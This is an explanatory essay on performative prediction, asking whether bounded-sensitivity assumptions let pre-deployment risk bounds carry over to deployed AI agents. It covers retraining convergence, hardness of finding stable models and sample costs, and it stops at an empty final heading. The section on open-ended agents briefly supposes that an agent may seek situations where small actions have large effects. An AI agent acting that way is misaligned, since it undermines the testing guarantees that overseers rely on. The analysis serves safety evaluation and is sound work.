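# Whether bounded-sensitivity assumptions can hold for capable open-ended AI agents

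## What does it mean to assume that an AI system's influence is bounded?

Bounded sensitivity is the assumption that a small change in an AI system changes its environment only a little. Statisticians rely on it when they use a risk estimate from testing to predict risk in real use, because a system in real use can alter the conditions that the test reproduced. The assumption comes from work on models that make predictions, such as credit scores and traffic forecasts. AI agents act on the world directly, over many steps, and it is much less clear that the assumption suits them.

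### Risk bounds for a fixed model

Suppose a developer runs an AI system on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3% or more, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The confidence level describes the procedure, which would produce a false claim at most one time in twenty if used repeatedly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard interval of this kind, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to the rate at which a language model produces harmful text.

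Agents add a difficulty because nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. In a trial on real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories, certifying that this chance was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

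Both calculations require the test tasks to come from the same probability distribution as the tasks the system will meet later, or from one that differs in a known way. Li and colleagues let a tester sample from a different distribution, but the tester must know how much more likely each task is in one than in the other. Testers will rarely know this for a shift that deployment itself causes, because nobody has observed the shift yet.

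In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) used a real credit dataset to simulate applicants who adjust their finances in response to a lender's model. Prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so on data from before the applicants reacted, but coverage fell well below 90% as their response grew stronger. More of the earlier data would not have helped, because it did not reflect that response.

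### Performativity and the distribution map

Performativity is the effect that deploying a model has on the data or environment the model then encounters. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides the formal framework. Its opening example is a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank charges that applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. Performativity can also make a prediction less accurate, as when a navigation service reports a clear road and drivers fill it.

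The framework's central device is the distribution map, written D. Let θ stand for a model, or more exactly for the list of numbers (parameters) that specifies it. Then D(θ) is the distribution of situations and outcomes that results from deploying θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the model's expected loss in the environment that its own deployment produces:

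PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate the two roles. Let φ be the model that was in use when the test data came in, and let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of the new model θ on that data. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

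An ordinary test estimates the first term. The bracket is the harm, or sometimes the benefit, caused by the environment's reaction, and we cannot estimate it from any amount of data from D(φ) without a further assumption about D.

Much of the literature aims for performative stability rather than low risk. A model, or a random mixture of models, is performatively stable if no fixed alternative would do better on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data gives no reason to switch. A stable model may still perform poorly, because deploying a different model might create a much easier environment.

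### Bounded sensitivity

To say that an environment moves "a little", one needs a distance between distributions. Two are in common use. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It lies between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

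W(P, Q) = min E[distance between z and z′],

where z follows P, z′ follows Q, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing them.

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can differ sharply. If everyone in a town earns exactly $30,000 and then gets a one-dollar raise, the total variation distance between the old and new incomes is 1, the maximum, because the event "earns exactly $30,000" has gone from certain to impossible. The Wasserstein distance is only one dollar. If instead one resident in a thousand loses a million dollars, the total variation distance is only 0.001, but the Wasserstein distance is $1,000.

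Bounded sensitivity with constant L is then the condition that, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ L × distance between θ and θ′.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition on the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance on the left and the straight-line distance between parameter lists on the right. Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation on the left because it limits the change in the probability of every event, including the event that the system fails. If L is zero, the model has no effect on the distribution.

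With a total variation bound in hand, the unobservable bracket in the performative risk becomes manageable. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bracket can be no larger than the total variation distance between D(θ) and D(φ), and so no larger than L times the change in the model. At the chosen confidence level,

risk after deployment ≤ measured loss + confidence width + L × change in the model.

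Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, use a bound of this form to adjust a decision threshold in small, safe steps. They place the sensitivity condition on the distribution of losses. The first two terms come from test data, but the last, which they call a performativity guard, has a constant that must exceed the true L. They concede that L is typically unknown, so the user has to estimate it from knowledge of the field.

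### A lending example

Mahrous and Di Pietro work out L for a simple lender. Applicants have scores between 0 and 1, and everyone at or above a cut-off θ gets a loan. The lender's decisions don't change the distribution of scores, but getting a loan changes a person's probability of repaying, perhaps because the money eases a shortage or the debt adds to a burden.

Suppose a loan changes an applicant's repayment probability by 0.3 and the density of scores never exceeds 2. Moving the cut-off by 0.1 then changes the decision only for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new cut-offs, who make up at most 2 × 0.1 = 20% of the total. Their repayment probabilities each change by 0.3, so the whole distribution shifts by at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in total variation. In general, the shift is at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 times the change in the cut-off, so L = 0.6.

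An event that had a 2% probability before the move therefore has at most an 8% probability after it. This guarantee may be weak, but the lender can tighten it by moving the cut-off in smaller steps. How large L can be before such guarantees fail is a separate question.

### Jumps, slope and range

In this example, a single applicant's probability of repaying jumps by 0.3 at the cut-off. The population still shifts smoothly as the cut-off moves, because few applicants are close to it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, warn that cut-offs are a common source of real discontinuities. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools step in to help. Whether such a jump carries over to the distribution map depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the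 lender's scores are coarse and a tenth of all applicants share a score of exactly 0.6. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to either 0.6001 or 0.600001 takes the loan away from all of them and moves the distribution by 0.03. As the increase gets smaller, the shift divided by the change in the model grows without limit, so no finite L exists.

Discussions of "bounded influence" often run three properties together, and the coarse lender helps to pull them apart.

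The weakest smoothness assumption is continuity, which only rules out jumps. This is enough for some purposes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a result from the 1950s, due to Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, that if an outcome between 0 and 1 depends continuously on the published forecast of it, then some forecast comes true after publication. But continuity doesn't limit how fast the outcome can change. If the probability of an accident is the square root of a setting θ, it never jumps, but raising θ from 0 to 0.0001 raises the probability by 0.01, a hundred times the change in θ, and this ratio grows without limit as the increase from 0 gets smaller.

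Under the Lipschitz condition, the environment changes by at most L times as much as the model does, which implies continuity. Because this limit grows with the change in the model, the environment can still change a lot when L is small if developers keep changing the model in the same direction.

A limit on total range caps how far the distribution can move. For the coarse lender, that limit is 0.3, because no change of cut-off moves any applicant's repayment probability by more than that. The lender still has no limit on slope, which is how much the distribution moves per unit change in the cut-off.

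*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives an example of the same contrast for systems that act. Such a system follows a policy, a rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. In the example, one action succeeds with probability 0.51 if the policy chooses it less than half the time, and with probability 0.49 otherwise. Every other action succeeds half the time. The paper leaves the size of the gap open, and these figures are one choice. Whatever the policy does, every success rate stays within 0.01 of one half. But raising the probability of choosing the first action from 0.4999 to 0.5 changes the policy by 0.0001 and lowers that action's success rate by 0.02, a ratio of 200. A smaller step across the halfway mark gives a larger ratio.

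The transition range, r, is the furthest that any policy can move the environment's rules of change from a fixed reference, whether smoothly or in jumps. Mandal sums the absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance, so r is 0.02 here. In this setting a finite slope always implies a finite range, because the distance between any two policies is bounded, but the example shows that a finite range does not imply a finite slope. The range implied by a finite slope may also be too large to be useful. With S possible situations and the same distance measure, a slope of L guarantees only that r is at most 2LS. Two distributions can never be more than 2 apart on this measure, so the bound rules nothing out once S reaches 1/L.

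### What counts as a small change in the model

A value of L is meaningful only if we specify how to measure a change in the model. Rescaling the lender's scores to run from 0 to 100 lowers L from 0.6 to 0.006, even though the bank and its customers behave as before.

Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in a model by the change in its parameters. This is natural for a single cut-off but awkward for a neural network, where the size of a parameter change can be a poor guide to the change in behaviour. For example, reordering a network's internal units gives a very different list of numbers that computes the same function. The inequality still holds in that case, since a large change in the model goes with no change in the world. But a tiny adjustment to one number may reverse thousands of decisions and force L up.

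Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measure the change between two models by their predictions instead of their parameters, averaging the squared difference between the models' outputs over the population. They argue that people respond only to a model's outputs. This measure lets them prove results for neural networks that the older theory could not cover. However, it requires a stricter distance between distributions, which becomes infinite if deploying one model makes possible an outcome that deploying the other rules out.

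Action probabilities are the natural way to compare an agent's policies. Let δ be the greatest total variation distance between two policies' action probabilities in any one situation. If δ is small, the policies have nearly the same action probabilities in every situation, but they may still lead to different situations after many steps.

### What the environment reacts to

The distribution map takes the whole model as its input, so in principle the world may respond to any detail of the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this is seldom realistic. Drivers, for example, respond to the route on the screen without knowing the navigation system's parameters. Most institutions keep their models private, so the public sees only the outputs.

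The difference affects L directly. Suppose an agent takes one action and the environment reacts to that action alone. The distribution of outcomes is then an average of the responses to each possible action, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If two policies differ by δ in total variation, their outcomes differ by at most δ, so L is at most 1. This limit doesn't apply to Mandal's step function, because its success rate depends on the policy's probability of choosing an action, which no single action reveals. A real environment could behave that way if it contained someone who had read the agent's code or had watched the agent long enough to learn its habits. One case Mandal has in mind is opponents in a game who revise their strategy whenever the agent revises its own.

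The original framework also assumes that the map has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, whatever happened in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming that the environment has already settled. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while borrowers may take years to work out what a lender rewards. Brown and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the present distribution. When the response depends on history, one unchanged model can move the environment a little each month and a great distance over a decade, so a bound on the monthly movement does not by itself bound the total.

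### Open-ended agents

An open-ended agent is an AI system that chooses its own intermediate steps over a long task, with actions and situations that nobody has listed in advance. A credit model, by contrast, only issues a score. Li, Hays and colleagues describe agents that work through long sessions, call software tools, use the internet and ask people for input. An agent's horizon, T, is the number of steps it takes before someone resets or checks it. Within one horizon, the agent's early actions help determine which situations it meets later, so the world's response depends on what the agent has already done, even if the world resets completely between runs. The agent may also have reasons to seek out situations where a small action has a large effect.

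Can any limit on the environment's response hold for a capable open-ended agent, so that a risk bound established in testing still applies after deployment? If no such limit holds in general, can restricting the agent's actions, limiting its capability, or training it on short-term objectives restore one?

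## Which guarantees fail when the environment responds strongly?

The effect of a large sensitivity constant L depends on the guarantee. If a developer tests one model and then deploys it, the risk bound loosens in proportion to L. If the developer keeps retraining the model on data from its own deployment, the process may never settle once L exceeds a threshold. Above a similar threshold, some guarantees about the settled model become impossible, however much data the developer collects.

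### A fixed model

The risk bound given earlier relies on the fact that, when the loss is between 0 and 1, the environment's reaction raises the expected loss by at most the total variation distance between the test and deployed environments. This is true because the expected loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds s, averaged over s from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities differs between the two environments by at most the total variation distance, so their average does too.

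If a new model fails on 1% of cases in the test environment, L is 0.5, and the new model differs from the old one by 0.1, the failure rate after deployment is at most 1% + 0.5 × 0.1 = 6%, before any allowance for sampling error. Without a value for L, the only limit on the total variation distance is 1, so the bound on the failure rate is 100%, which is useless.

The 6% bound can't be improved without knowing more about the environment, because the 5% of cases that shift could all turn from successes into failures. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove the same kind of bound for prediction intervals. An interval with 90% coverage on the old data still has at least 85% coverage after the distribution shifts by 0.05.

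This bound does not change abruptly when L reaches 1. In the example, raising L to 5 raises the bound to 51%, and the developer can bring it back to 6% by changing the model by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

A small Wasserstein distance between two populations does not by itself limit how much their failure rates differ, because a tiny change can turn a success into a failure. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Wasserstein distance to the losses. If the distribution of losses moves by at most 0.05 in this distance, the average loss also changes by at most 0.05.

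### Testing a model in its own environment

One might object that a fixed model needs no L. The developer can deploy it, wait for the environment to react, and then measure the failure rate. The test data then come from D(θ) itself, so there is no shift to bound.

This is correct, and Mahrous and Di Pietro rely on it in the last step of their method. They fix a predictor, deploy it, and then draw a fresh sample to set the width of the intervals. Coverage in that environment then holds for any L.

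But the trial has to match the intended deployment. A navigation service that tries out a new route on a hundred drivers won't learn what happens when a million drivers take it. The environment must also have finished reacting, and the developer must not change the model afterwards, since any update produces a new environment. The trial also exposes people to the model's failures before anyone knows how common they are. That may be acceptable for a route planner, but not for a system that could do irreversible harm. A developer who wants a bound before the first deployment, or before a later update, still needs some limit on the environment's response.

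### Retraining

Developers often deal with a changing environment by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues analysed the simplest version, in which each new model is the one with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

Whether this process settles depends on L and two properties of the loss. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. The strong convexity m is the smallest curvature of the loss as the model varies. When m is large, the loss rises steeply around its minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

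Suppose two deployed models differ by some amount Δ. Their data then differ by at most LΔ in Wasserstein distance, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βLΔ. Because the loss curves by at least m, its minimum moves by at most βLΔ/m. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by at most Lβ/m. If

Lβ/m < 1,

the gaps shrink, and retraining converges to a single performatively stable model. This result assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues need Lβ/m to be below one half.

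Both cases can occur when a model predicts a single number. Suppose publishing the prediction θ makes the average observed value 1 + Lθ. If the loss is half the squared error, so that β and m both equal 1, the best new prediction is the average just observed.

| Round | Prediction when L = 0.5 | Prediction when L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
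| Eventually | settles at 2 | grows without limit |

Every prediction in the table matches the data that produced it, so a test on those data would show no bias in either column. The errors appear only after deployment, when the three retrained predictions are wrong by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 with L at 0.5, and by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 with L at 1.5. The fixed-model bound follows the same pattern because its last term is L times the latest change in the model, which shrinks toward zero when retraining converges and grows when it diverges.

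The condition on L can't simply be dropped. For any β and m, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge once Lβ/m reaches 1. If the loss has no curvature, it can fail at any positive L. If the environment's response jumps, a stable prediction may not even exist. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 1 if the prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever.

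Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, train for the worst case by choosing each new model to perform well on every distribution close to the observed data. In their credit-scoring simulation, this gave higher accuracy after deployment than ordinary training whenever applicants reacted to the model. But their proof of convergence still requires a contraction factor below 1, and that factor contains L and a further term from the search for the worst case. Their method protects against errors in measuring the current environment, but the next deployment can still change the environment by more than those errors.

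### Finding a stable model by other means

A stable model can exist even when retraining diverges. In the example with L at 1.5, a prediction of −2 is stable, because it produces an average of 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2. Retraining moves away from it, since a prediction that misses −2 by 0.1 leads to one that misses by 0.15. Anyone who knows the formula can solve for −2 directly.

In practice, models have many parameters and the distribution map is unknown. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis does not cover environments that respond continuously but strongly, with Lβ/m far above 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once Lβ/m is even slightly above 1, so the difficulty is not specific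 to retraining.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. A standard picture is a huge maze of separate one-way paths. Someone at the start of a path knows that it ends somewhere, but may have to walk an astronomical distance to get there. The hardest problems in the class are called PPAD-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The class includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. No fast general method is known, and Anagnostides and colleagues consider one unlikely.

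The proof's hard cases use only a squared loss, an environment that shifts linearly with the model, and parameters confined between 0 and 1. Without those limits, a stable model could be found by solving a set of linear equations. The limits make the problem harder because any parameter may be at either limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Efficient methods exist in a narrow range where Lβ/m is just above 1, but this range shrinks as the required accuracy rises. With an error tolerance of 0.001 on the paper's measure of stability, there are already hard cases at an Lβ/m of about 1.07.

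Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture about computing. If an algorithm can learn about the environment only by deploying a model and seeing which model would be best on the resulting data, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. A developer could try to bring Lβ/m back below 1 by penalizing large parameters, which raises m, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

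These are worst-case results, so a particular environment with a large L may still be easy. They also concern a single model, so they don't apply to Farina and Perdomo's approach, which accepts a random mixture of models. Such a mixture can be stable for any distribution map.

### Coverage at the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro study how reliable a system's prediction sets are once retraining has settled. A prediction set lists the outcomes that a method identifies as plausible, and a 90% set must contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. A set that lists every possible outcome always meets this requirement but is uninformative, so they also require the set to exclude some outcomes at least some of the time.

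They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both properties at the stable point in every environment with that L. This holds for any finite amount of data, even if the method chooses which models to deploy as it learns.

The proof uses two environments that look almost identical. In each, a model publishes a probability θ that some event will happen. In the first environment, the event's true probability is slightly higher than θ, say by 0.001, but never above 0.999. In the second, it is lower than θ by the same amount, but never below 0.001. If the model publishes 50%, the event happens 50.1% of the time in the first environment and 49.9% of the time in the second.

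Retraining sets each new forecast to the rate just observed. The forecast slowly rises to 99.9% in the first environment and slowly falls to 0.1% in the second, then stops. A useful 90% set at the stable point must therefore contain only "the event happens" in the first environment and only "it doesn't happen" in the second. But for any given forecast, the event rates in the two environments differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. The developer could tell this pair apart with enough data, but for any fixed amount of data there is another pair whose rates are too close to distinguish reliably.

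In both environments, the event's probability changes by at most as much as the forecast does, so L is exactly 1. Strong influence is enough to make the guarantee fail, even when the environment responds without jumps.

The threshold of 1 depends on the units because L does. In this construction, the model's parameter is a probability, so the model and the outcome share a scale. If the same forecasts were written as percentages, L would be 0.01, but the two environments would be just as hard to tell apart. An L below 1 means little until someone has checked that, on the chosen scale, a value below 1 means a change in the model comes back weakened, rather than at full strength, after passing through the environment and retraining.

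When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs more data. Suppose the event's probability is a + Lθ in one environment and a + h + Lθ in another, where h is a small difference. The stable forecasts are a/(1 − L) and (a + h)/(1 − L), which differ by h/(1 − L). At L = 0.9, a difference of 0.001 that is hard to detect at any single deployment becomes a difference of 0.01 at the stable point. To keep the final error fixed, the developer must make the initial measurement 1/(1 − L) times more precise. Since statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this multiplies the data required by about

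1/(1 − L)².

The factor is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. A task that needs 1,000 samples in an environment that doesn't react would need about 100,000 at L = 0.9. This is a lower limit, up to constants. Mahrous and Di Pietro come close to it with a method that requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and Lβ/m below 1. Their method for a finite list of models doesn't require the loss to be smooth or strongly convex, but the number of samples it needs grows as 1/(1 − L)³, a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9.

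Their simulations broadly fit the theory. In one, they varied L from 0 to 0.7 and recorded the smallest sample that brought coverage to within 2 percentage points of its 90% target. The results lay close to the fitted line 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 samples at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7, roughly a sixfold increase. Scaling by 1/(1 − L)² alone would give an elevenfold increase, but the constant 97 in the fitted line does not grow with L.

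In a simulation of the two environments from the proof, the difference between them shrank as the sample grew. The failure rate was 100% at 5,000 samples and above, and nearly all of these failures were sets that listed both outcomes. The rate was lower at 500 samples (about 74%) and 1,000 samples (about 89%). Mahrous and Di Pietro attribute this to the larger difference between the environments at those sizes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the difference was even larger at 100 samples, where the failure rate was also 100%.

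When L is 1 or above, they advise weakening the feedback by limiting how strongly the predictor changes decisions, rather than collecting more data.

### Loosening a system in small steps

Performative Risk Control, a procedure from Li and colleagues, reapplies the fixed-model bound at every step. It suits systems with one adjustable setting, where a stricter setting never increases the loss and the strictest has zero loss. For example, a lender that approves some applications automatically can start at the strictest setting, which sends every application to a human reviewer.

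At each round, the operators collect data under the current setting. They then move to the loosest setting that satisfies

measured loss + confidence width + guard × step ≤ target.

The measured loss is the loss the new setting would have had on the data just collected. The step is the distance between the old and new settings, and the guard is a number the operators choose to be at least as large as L. The operators deploy the new setting, collect new data and repeat until the permitted step is too small to be worthwhile.

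Suppose the target is 5%, the measured loss is 2% for every setting under consideration, and the confidence width is 1%. This leaves 2% for the environment's reaction. The operators can then take a step of 0.04 if the guard is 0.5, but only 0.004 if the guard is 5.

The rule is safe because the environment's reaction adds at most L × step to the risk, and the operators have already set aside guard × step. If they choose a guard smaller than L, the reaction can add more risk than they set aside. With a guard of 0.5 and a true L of 5, the step of 0.04 could add 20 percentage points, for a total risk of up to 23%.

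Too large a guard also causes problems, because it makes each step smaller and so requires more rounds. The operators must divide their permitted chance of error among all the rounds, which widens the confidence interval in each. With the same amount of data per round, they may then have to stop further below the target.

No finite guard protects against a sudden jump in the failure rate. In the example, guard × step is 2% whichever guard the operators choose, because a larger guard shortens the step in proportion. If the failure rate rises by 10 percentage points as soon as the setting crosses some point, the step that crosses it breaks the target, however short the step is. If the operators knew the maximum size of a jump, they could set that amount aside in advance, but a 5% target has no room for a 10-point jump.

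Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a real credit dataset with a simulated response. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3, and did so whenever this was enough to win automatic approval. The loss was the share of all applicants who were approved automatically and later had a serious delinquency. The sample was balanced so that about half the applicants had a serious delinquency. The target loss was 30%, and the procedure was designed to finish no more than 8.2 percentage points below it. Each round used 2,000 cases, and the permitted chance of error over a whole run was 10%.

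The researchers calculated that L was at most 1.38 by multiplying the share of delinquent applicants (0.432) by the highest density of their predicted scores (3.20). As in the earlier lending example, L is finite because the scores are spread out, even though individual applicants' responses jump.

Over 1,000 runs, guards of 1 and 2 almost never produced a final risk outside the intended range. Guards of 0.5 and 0.8 also kept the final risk under control, although both are well below 1.38, the calculated limit on L. The failure rate passed 10% only when the guard was somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The calculated limit was therefore cautious, perhaps by a factor of three or more, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had written the applicants' response themselves.

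A second experiment used the average of the worst 10% of losses, a measure closer to what matters for rare, severe failures. A shift in the losses can fall entirely within that worst tenth, where it counts ten times as much as in the overall average, so the guard must be at least ten times L. In this experiment L was at most 0.205, so the guarantee required a guard of 2.05, and Li and colleagues raised the sample to 10,000 cases per round. By the same formula, controlling the average of the worst 1% of losses would require a guard of a hundred times L.

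## What can be guaranteed with no limit on how the environment responds?

Anagnostides and colleagues found that searching for a single stable model is intractable. A developer who accepts a random mixture of models can avoid this problem as well as the failures of retraining. Farina and Perdomo prove that every distribution map, even one with jumps, has a mixture that is as close to stable as desired, so the guarantee does not require a value for L. However, it does not limit how much harm the models do, and only a weaker version holds for agents that act over many steps.

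### Stability from low regret

The theorem concerns a learner that updates its model round by round. In round t it deploys a model θₜ, observes a case zₜ drawn from D(θₜ), and uses all the cases so far to choose the next model. After N rounds, its regret is

Regret = [ℓ(z₁; θ₁) + … + ℓ(z_N; θ_N)] − min over θ of [ℓ(z₁; θ) + … + ℓ(z_N; θ)].

The first bracket is the learner's total loss, and the second is the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same cases. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by N shrinks to zero as N grows, even if an adversary picks each case after seeing θₜ. When the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), many familiar methods are no-regret, including gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each case in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

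Farina and Perdomo consider the mixture that picks each of θ₁ to θ_N with equal probability. They show that, on average over the random draws, no fixed alternative beats this mixture by more than Regret/N on the data the mixture produces.

We can see why by comparing θₜ with any alternative model θ′. The true advantage of θ′ in round t is the expected loss of θₜ minus that of θ′, both measured on D(θₜ). Its observed advantage is the same difference on the single case zₜ. The observed advantage may be too high or too low, but the error averages out to zero because zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ) and the learner fixed θₜ before seeing it.

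The running total of these errors is a martingale. Like a gambler's total winnings from fair bets, it has an expected value of zero, no matter how the gambler uses past results to choose the next bet. The average true advantage of θ′ therefore has the same expected value as its average observed advantage, and the observed average is at most Regret/N by the definition of regret.

This argument doesn't involve comparing the environment under one model with the environment under another, so it doesn't matter whether D is smooth. The limitation is that the result concerns the whole collection of models rather than the last one.

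Regret/N can shrink fairly quickly. If predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, Regret/N is at most (1 + ln N)/N for a learner that retrains on all past cases. This bound is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

### The threshold example

In the earlier example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, the outcome is 0 if the prediction θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable. Even 1/2 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining would change the prediction to 1.

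Consider an even mixture of the predictions 0.5 and 0.51. Predicting 0.5 produces an outcome of 1 and a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0.51 produces an outcome of 0 and a squared error of about 0.26, so the average loss is 0.255. The mixture's data contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the best fixed prediction for them is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The incentive to switch is therefore only 0.005, and replacing 0.51 with 0.501 reduces it to 0.0005.

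A developer can find this mixture without knowing the threshold. Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest, gives the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. From the third prediction onwards, every second one is 1/2, and the others fall towards 1/2.

The mixture's loss of about 1/4 is also close to the lowest any prediction can achieve here. A prediction of 1/2 or less misses an outcome of 1 by at least 1/2, and a higher prediction misses an outcome of 0 by more than 1/2. Stability and low risk happen to coincide in this example.

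### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem assumes that the environment responds to the model drawn from the mixture. Farina and Perdomo argue that this assumption is realistic for the Wisconsin schools, because students respond to the particular prediction made about them. The assumption would be less realistic if people learned that an institution was randomising and changed their behaviour in response to the mixture as a whole.

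The loss must also allow low regret, which in practice usually means that it is convex in the parameters, and a neural network's loss generally isn't. Farina and Perdomo's second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, contains an example with a non-convex loss where every mixture is far from stable. The model chooses a number between 0 and 1, the environment always copies it, and the loss is greatest when the two match. Whatever mixture the developer deploys, switching to one of the endpoints, 0 or 1, would appear to lower the loss by at least 1/4.

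Farina and Perdomo extend the proof to environments with memory, where each distribution can depend in any way on every model deployed so far. The guarantee is then that no fixed model would have done much better on the same data than the sequence of models the learner actually deployed. It does not predict what the environment will do in the next round.

### Reaching stability in fewer deployments

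Each round of the original method deploys a new model. For a general convex loss, halving the tolerated incentive to switch can require four times as many rounds. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but could deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

Their September 2026 method needs far fewer deployments when the model has few parameters. After each deployment, it estimates the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, any alternative on the uphill side would do worse than the deployed model on those data, so the method rules out those alternatives. The remaining alternatives might still beat every model tried so far. Once this remaining set is small enough, the method uses no further data to compute weights for the models already tried, such that no alternative beats the weighted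 mixture by more than the tolerance.

With d parameters and a tolerance of ε, the number of deployments is d × log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance therefore adds a roughly fixed number of deployments. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is below about 1/d. But a number of deployments proportional to d is infeasible for a network with a billion parameters.

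If Lβ/m is at most 1, the developer can replace the method's final mixture with a single model whose parameters are the mixture's average, and that model is stable too. Bounded sensitivity is therefore still useful here, because it lets the developer get a stable model without randomisation. This works even when Lβ/m is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail.

### Stable but harmful

Suppose deploying any model produces an environment in which every model has the maximum loss of 1. No alternative would do better on the resulting data, so every model is perfectly stable even though it fails completely. The failing models would remain stable even if deploying one other model produced a harmless environment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

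Retraining a model until it is stable can even make it worse. Consider a fund that chooses how much to invest, θ, and earns zθ − θ²/2, where z is the return per unit and θ²/2 is a cost. The fund's buying raises the return, so z = 0.8θ. If it invests 1, the return is 0.8 and it earns 0.3. At that return, the best investment appears to be 0.8, but investing 0.8 lowers the return to 0.64 and the profit to 0.19. Further retraining shrinks both the investment and the profit toward zero, because investing nothing is the only stable choice, even though it is the least profitable.

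In this example L and Lβ/m are both 0.8, so retraining converges, in line with the theory. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen whenever Lβ/m lies between 1/2 and 1, and that the loss from settling on the stable model instead of the best one can be arbitrarily large. With weaker feedback, stable models can come close to minimising the performative risk, but a developer who assumes no limit on L cannot rely on this.

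*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them, but that these predictions are often undesirable. For example, the bank in the earlier example may correctly predict a default only because it raised the interest rate.

The no-regret argument does provide one direct bound on harm. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then after 1,000 rounds the mixture's performative risk is, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.04 above the learner's average observed loss. This holds for any L, provided the environment has no memory. But the developer can calculate this bound only after deploying all 1,000 models and suffering their losses, so it has the same drawback as testing a fixed model in its own environment.

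### Agents that act over many steps

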